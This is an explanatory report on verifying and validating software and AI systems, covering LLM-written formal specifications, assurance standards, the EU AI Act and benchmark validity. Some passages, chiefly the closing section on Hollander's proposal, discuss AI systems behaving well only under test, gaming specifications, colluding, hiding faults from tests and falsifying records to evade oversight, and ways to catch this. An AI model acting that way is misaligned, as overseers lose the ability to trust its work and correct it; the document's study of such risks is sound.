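Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. For each program, three language models wrote a formal specification from the problem's description and the program, without being told whether the program was correct. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification. If a specification is faithful, a correct program should pass and a flawed one should fail.

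A flawed program can meet its specification if the specification is too weak or contains the same error. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, but always returns a. It meets a specification that requires the result to be either a or b, which is too weak to expose the bug. It also meets a specification that requires the result to equal a, which contains the same error. It fails a specification that captures the intended behavior, which requires the result to be one of the two numbers and at least as large as each.

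| Model | Correct programs that passed | Flawed programs that passed | Flawed programs given a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 24.3% |

Few flawed programs passed, but few correct ones did either, so the useful comparison is between the first two columns. With GPT-5.5's specifications, a correct program was about seven times as likely to pass as a flawed one, so a pass was reasonably good evidence that a program was correct. With GPT-5.4-mini's, it was only 1.6 times as likely, so a pass was very weak evidence. For all three models, most false passes came from specifications into which the model had copied the program's flaw. This was true of 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 false passes.

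A failed proof is even harder to interpret. With GPT-5.5, about 96% of the flawed programs failed verification, but only 26% had a specification that described the problem faithfully. The others had problems such as a syntax error or a wrong specification, or had a specification too complicated for the researchers to classify.

Asking a model to revise its specification after each failed proof helped overall, but not reliably. A failed proof is a good reason to change the specification if the program is correct. But if the program is flawed, the proof may have failed because the specification is right, and revising it further can bring it closer to the buggy behaviour. After such revisions, the number of faithful specifications GPT-5.5 produced for flawed programs fell slightly, from 256 to 251.

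A method that had the models reason about the code in ordinary language, without a formal proof, was much better at telling correct programs from flawed ones. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 used it to accept 87.5% of the correct programs and only 6.4% of the flawed ones. These results are not conclusive, because Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and gave each proof attempt 30 seconds, and stronger models have since come out. But a better prover would not remove the basic problem, because it is very easy to prove that flawed code meets a specification copied from its own bug.

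Developers can test the specification itself. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, checked whether AI-written specifications accepted known correct results and rejected known wrong ones. In the example of the larger number, such a test could pair the inputs 3 and 5 with the result 3, which the weak specification would wrongly accept. The best model they tried, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of 164 tasks. This figure probably understates how many of its specifications were good, because the model also had trouble with the proofs needed for the checks. Even for specifications written by human experts, it could complete the proofs on all the correct results for only 30% of the tasks.

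The method needs results that somebody already knows to be right or wrong, and the people who supply them are doing validation. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a cautious division of labour for a compression library, in which AI agents constructed proofs over 1,595 sessions while humans kept authority over the specifications and the models of the code.

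### Stable requirements and guaranteed safe AI

In 1979 Boehm thought formal methods best suited software with very stable requirements, which made the methods practical, and a very high need for freedom from faults, which made them necessary. His examples included security kernels and the software that controls the release of nuclear weapons. He expected formal methods to suit more problems as they improved, but he warned that a proof gives "considerably less than a full guarantee", partly because researchers had found errors in published proofs.

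Proof checkers have largely dealt with those errors, and AI has made it easier to redo a proof when requirements change. Boehm's rule still helps explain why one pipeline could handle 123 libraries, since "never crashes" is about as stable as a requirement gets. What people want from a chatbot is much less stable, and easier proofs do not help developers who cannot say what to prove.

Some researchers nevertheless want to prove safety properties of AI systems that act in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Tegmark, set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. For an AI system running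 a chemical plant, the world model might describe how valves and heaters affect pressure, and the specification might be that no tank ever exceeds a certain pressure. (In the Zave–Jackson formula, that would be a requirement, because it concerns the world and not only the controller.)

Supporters of the programme argue that testing is weak because a capable system will meet situations that no tester imagined, and it may behave well only when it detects a test. A proof covers every situation in the world model, and a regulator could check it without trusting the AI or the company that built it.

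The obvious objection is that no proof validates the world model or the specification. If the model assumes that a corroded valve works, the tank still bursts even though the theorem is true. Großmann gives a harder case, in which an AI system helps a drug company to optimise how a protein binds. The work looks harmless given what is known at the time, but becomes dangerous when a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. No world model could have included the pathogen, because it did not yet exist.

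Proponents accept that people must validate both the world model and the specification, but reply that this is manageable. Both are explicit, so experts can inspect and criticise them, which they can't easily do with a neural network's learned goals. The specification doesn't need to capture all human values if it rules out particular disasters. The model can cover a range of possible valve behaviours to allow for uncertainty, and a monitor can switch the plant to a simple backup controller when the plant's readings stop matching the model.

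*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay on formal verification, argues that proving more of a system can reduce the number of specifications people have to trust. Suppose engineers prove an application, its compiler and its processor correct as a single unit. If the application's proof relied on a false assumption about the compiler, the combined proof would fail. So people need to trust only the top specification, which states what the whole system should do, and the bottom one, which describes whatever the lowest layer runs on. The essay's examples include a garage-door opener that only the holder of a secret key can operate. Its top specification is short enough for anyone to check. But if that specification doesn't require the door to stop when a child is underneath, the proof doesn't show that it will.

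These replies seem strong for a chemical plant, where engineers know the physics and agree on what a disaster is. They are much weaker for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a good model of how its advice will affect them. Security properties are probably a more realistic first target. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank work on AI security, and formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. One aim is to stop an AI system from sending out data without authorisation. Engineers could plausibly prove that a server's software blocks every unapproved connection, since they know how computers and networks behave. They would still need another way to stop the system from persuading an employee to carry the data out on a disk.

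## Assembling the evidence that assurance standards ask for

After developers have tested and proved what they can, they still have to convince others, such as customers, regulators or their own managers, that the system is fit to use. They do this with a file of evidence, and several standards describe what belongs in it. US government documents call the work behind such a file TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation).

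NIST's *Outline* (2025), an early plan for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), uses evaluation as the umbrella term for any documented judgement of how far a system meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one method of evaluation, in which people measure something by following a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. The four terms are therefore not successive stages. A supplier could verify a system by testing it against the client's specification or by reviewing documents. The client could validate the same system by testing it on a week of real work or by interviewing staff.

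NIST bases its definitions of verification and validation on ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. Verification ensures that the results of development meet the requirements that went into it, and validation ensures that the product meets the requirements for its intended use. Verifying a system requires only its specification, but NIST adds that nobody can validate a system without knowing its use case, its context and what the organisation using it requires. This condition causes a lot of trouble for AI.

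### IEEE 1012

IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the general standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware of all kinds. Under the current edition, IEEE (2024), engineers check the output of each development stage against that stage's requirements. They also check that the product suits its intended use and meets its users' needs. This second check goes further than Boehm's formal definition of validation, which covered only compliance with the requirements.

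How much work engineers must do depends on the system's integrity level. The 2016 edition, IEEE's *System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation*, sets minimum tasks for each of four levels. Engineers usually assign the level based on how bad and how likely a failure would be. A program that suggests songs might be at level 1, while the train-door controller would be at or near level 4.

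An annex to the standard divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means the reviewers form their own view of the problem and did not develop the system. Managerial independence means they choose what to examine, and financial independence means the developer cannot cut their budget. Systems whose failure could kill people usually need all three. In AI documents, "independent" often means only technical independence.

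### Law, voluntary standards and drafts

Organisations that follow NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) document a system's intended purpose and context, demonstrate that it is valid and reliable, and record where the results might not carry over to new conditions. This evidence covers both of Boehm's questions. The framework also calls for regular assessment by independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers, so colleagues from another team may be enough.

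The framework calls for TEVV but doesn't settle how to do it, and NIST has been trying to fill the gap with two drafts, neither of which is binding. The first is a planned TEVV standard, which NIST still listed as an outline in July 2026. NIST intends to submit the text to a US committee, which could propose it to the international bodies ISO and IEC. Their members could then rewrite it. In August 2026 NIST also released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives. The comment period closed on 6 October.

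A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but the auditor examines how the company manages AI, not whether a particular product works. In 2020 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI-based systems. It offers guidance, and companies cannot be certified against it. NIST intends its framework to fit around ISO/IEC standards on AI testing.

The European Union's AI Act is law, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. These systems could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example in hiring or policing. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, will have to test them against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit the intended purpose. They will also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these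 rules in July 2026. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Providers may comply in another way, but they then have to show that they meet the requirements.

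By October 2026 the AI Act had only one such standard, EN 18286, which covers a provider's quality management system. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first, with others to follow on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A provider can therefore follow an official standard for organising its checks, but not yet for most of what those checks must cover.

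The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces, defines validation as verification in which the specified requirements are also adequate for an intended purpose. Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which may work perfectly but still needs validation before a laboratory uses it on human blood serum. The draft adds that validation in this sense has no direct connection with the validation datasets of machine learning. The warning is useful because the AI Act's rules on data use "validation" in the machine-learning sense, so a provider could truthfully report that it had used validation data without having asked whether the system suits its purpose.

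The draft defines its main terms narrowly. The "intended purpose" is whatever the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A "requirement" must be stated and obligatory, and the drafters deleted the words "generally implied" from the original definition. "Quality" means compliance with the Act, and CEN notes that this leaves out the customer expectations that ISO 9001, the general quality standard, includes. That is reasonable for a legal standard, since an inspector can hardly enforce an unstated expectation. But a provider's file could conform to the standard while some of the users' needs remain unmet.

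The draft does list consulting the people affected, along with testing in real conditions, as a way to check that a provider has controlled risks to fundamental rights. It puts both under verification, but asking people whether a system will harm them is mostly validation, because their answers can show that the requirements themselves are wrong.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Must the requirements suit the use? | Who judges |
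|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1012-2024 | Voluntary standard | Yes, including user needs | Full independence is usual at the highest level |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework | Yes | Independent assessors or internal experts outside the front-line team |
| NIST TEVV outline | Early draft | Yes, once the use is known | Assessors with "appropriate" independence, still to be spelled out |
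| NIST TEVV-Athlon | Draft | The organisation sets its own objectives | The organisation designs the assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | It covers management, not one product's fitness | An outside auditor, for a certificate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law, not yet applicable | Yes, for the provider's stated purpose | Usually the provider, with outside bodies for some biometric systems and regulated products |
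| EN 18286 | Voluntary harmonised standard | Yes, for the provider's stated purpose (in the 2025 draft) | The provider, with internal or external audits |

For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, the provider assesses its own system without an outside examiner.

### A file for one system

Suppose a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when a caller seems to be describing a cardiac arrest. Software that classifies emergency calls is on the Act's high-risk list. An assessor would want a file like this:

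| Item | What the file contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The software advises trained dispatchers in one city and never sends an ambulance itself | Sets the terms for validation |
| Domain assumptions | Callers speak the local language, the line is clear, and dispatchers act on alerts | Is it the right system? |
| Specification, with reasons | An alert within 60 seconds for at least 90% of cardiac arrests, and false alerts on at most 3% of other calls | Is it the right system? |
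| Verification results | Alerts in time for 372 of 400 recorded cardiac arrests, and 12 false alerts on 400 other calls | Did the company build it right? |
| Trial with dispatchers | A comparison of how they handle calls with and without alerts | Is it the right system? |
| Independent review | Tests on calls that the company has never held, and a critique of its assumptions | Both |
| Monitoring after release | Missed arrests, false alerts, complaints and changes in the calls | Both |

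The software passes verification because it catches 93% of arrests and raises false alerts on exactly 3% of the other calls. In the test, 372 of its 384 alerts (97%) were correct, which makes it look as if dispatchers could trust nearly every alert.

They could not, because half of the test calls were cardiac arrests. If the city receives 200,000 calls a year and 1% of them are cardiac arrests, the same error rates produce:

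- true alerts: 93% × 2,000 = 1,860
- false alerts: 3% × 198,000 = 5,940

Fewer than one alert in four would be correct. The software would still meet its specification, but the control room would get about 16 false alerts a day, and dispatchers might learn to ignore every alert.

Only a trial can show what dispatchers will do. Blomberg and colleagues ran one in Copenhagen with similar software and published the results in 2021. On its own, the software recognised 85% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers working without it. Among the calls it flagged, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1% of arrests, and those who did not see it recognised 90.5%. That difference is small enough to be chance, so software that recognises more arrests than dispatchers can still add little when they use it.

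The file should also state what the evaluators left out. NIST wants reports to explain what evaluators could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they made their choices. One of its examples is an organisation that sets out to assess a system's security but examines only the model and not the infrastructure around it. The emergency-call company would make the same mistake if it tested its model on studio-quality recordings and left out the phone line and the alert screen.

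Evidence also goes out of date, for example if a new phone network changes the sound of calls or the city's population changes. If the company wanted to sell the same software for recognising strokes, it would need new validation, however good the old results were, because the intended purpose would be different. Under the AI Act, an unplanned change of that kind to a system already on the market counts as a substantial modification and requires a fresh assessment.

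### What a test score shows

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which measures what AI systems can do, directly compared test results with the judgement of the people who would use the work. The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which coding agents fix real problems from open-source projects and an automatic grader tests the results. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into three of those projects, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or an AI had written them.

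Maintainers can disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so METR set a baseline by having them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68%. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the automatic grader's scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers', and maintainers would not have accepted roughly half the AI changes that passed the tests.

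The maintainers' review served as both verification and validation, because it found both kinds of failure. Some changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, which were verification failures that the tests had missed. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Where the tests and the task description did not cover those conventions, these were validation failures, because the agents met a specification that left out what the maintainers needed.

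The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025, so the gap may well be different now. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the grader's, but this finding is weak and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that had led the field at their release.

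Tests can also fail valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from open-source projects are often too strict for a benchmark because developers wrote them to check one particular change. An agent that solves the problem another way can fail. METR saw little of this. When maintainers reviewed work that had failed the grader, they found valid solutions to only one of 27 problems. But the sample was small, and people had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests.

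These problems extend well beyond coding. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or safety. They found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. These weaknesses undermined the conclusions people drew from the scores. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models.

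An assessor can use a benchmark score as evidence that a system does well on tasks like those in the benchmark, under the same conditions. To count the score towards validation, the assessor must also argue that the benchmark resembles the intended use. In the METR study, that argument would have failed if the intended use was to accept an agent's work without review.

### Models with no single intended use

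All these documents tie validation to an intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model may draft a birthday message, summarise a contract and check a drug dose, so it has no obvious integrity level under IEEE 1012 either. Assuring every use as strictly as the drug dose check would take far more work than a birthday message warrants, and assuring every use as loosely as the birthday message would be dangerous.

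The knowledge needed for validation is also split between organisations. As NIST points out, a model's developer is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will apply it. The end user knows the requirements and the context but lacks the developer's technical insight.

If an ambulance service builds its alert system on a general-purpose model, the natural solution is to divide the work. The model's developer can verify the model against its published policy and report known weaknesses, and the ambulance service can validate the finished system with its own dispatchers. This seems right, but it depends on the developer sharing enough information and announcing every update. If the developer replaces the model without notice, the ambulance service's trial no longer covers the system in use.

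The division also works poorly for a general assistant that people use directly. No one between the developer and the user defines a use and validates the assistant for it, and an agent given a broad goal may choose tasks that neither the developer nor the user had in mind.

According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but developers who follow the code are not presumed to comply with the law.

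### Hollander's proposal

Yoav Hollander (2025), who led the creation of three standards used in verification and validation, proposes to bring back the intended use for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. People would ask an AGI to design and verify a limited machine for a task, such as a self-driving car or a "machine" for curing cancer, instead of asking it to do the task itself. The machine would not be allowed to improve itself freely, and every new version would have to go through the same checks as the last.

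The checks come from safety-critical industries, and they rely on a measure called coverage. Engineers list the ways in which situations can differ and record which combinations they have tried. For a car, 10 manoeuvres, 8 kinds of traffic, 5 kinds of weather and 4 levels of light give:

10 × 8 × 5 × 4 = 1,600 combinations

A million simulated kilometres on a dry motorway at noon would cover very few combinations of driving conditions. Engineers can use the coverage record to find untested combinations and then simulate them, such as a left turn across heavy traffic in fog at night. The results become evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. People audit the safety case and can veto deployment.

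This improves on an average score because people can see what nobody has tested. Hollander also expects broad scenario tests to expose most specification gaming, which engineers would then treat as ordinary bugs. That is plausible for a car that cuts a corner in the simulator, but less plausible for exploits that depend on something missing from the list, just as the pedestrian detector's developers never thought of wheelchair users. Testing all 1,600 combinations also proves little if the simulator models wet brakes incorrectly, since the simulator's accuracy is itself a domain assumption.

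Hollander acknowledges other limits. The method requires an AGI that obediently does the job, and incentives that stop several AIs from colluding. Under tight competitive deadlines, it would give only partial assurance. It also does not solve scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its overseers. An AGI that builds the machine and runs the tests could hide a fault from both the machine and the tests.

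He replies that scheming could in theory defeat any method of oversight, but his method would at least make scheming riskier. Every run leaves records that people can inspect, and they can easily request a new simulation at any time, so a scheming AI could never be sure of escaping notice. He also thinks these spot checks would strengthen other measures against collusion, such as rewarding AIs that report one another. But the checks would do little against an AI that can falsify the records or build a fault that no requested scenario triggers, so someone other than the AGI should control the simulator and the logs.
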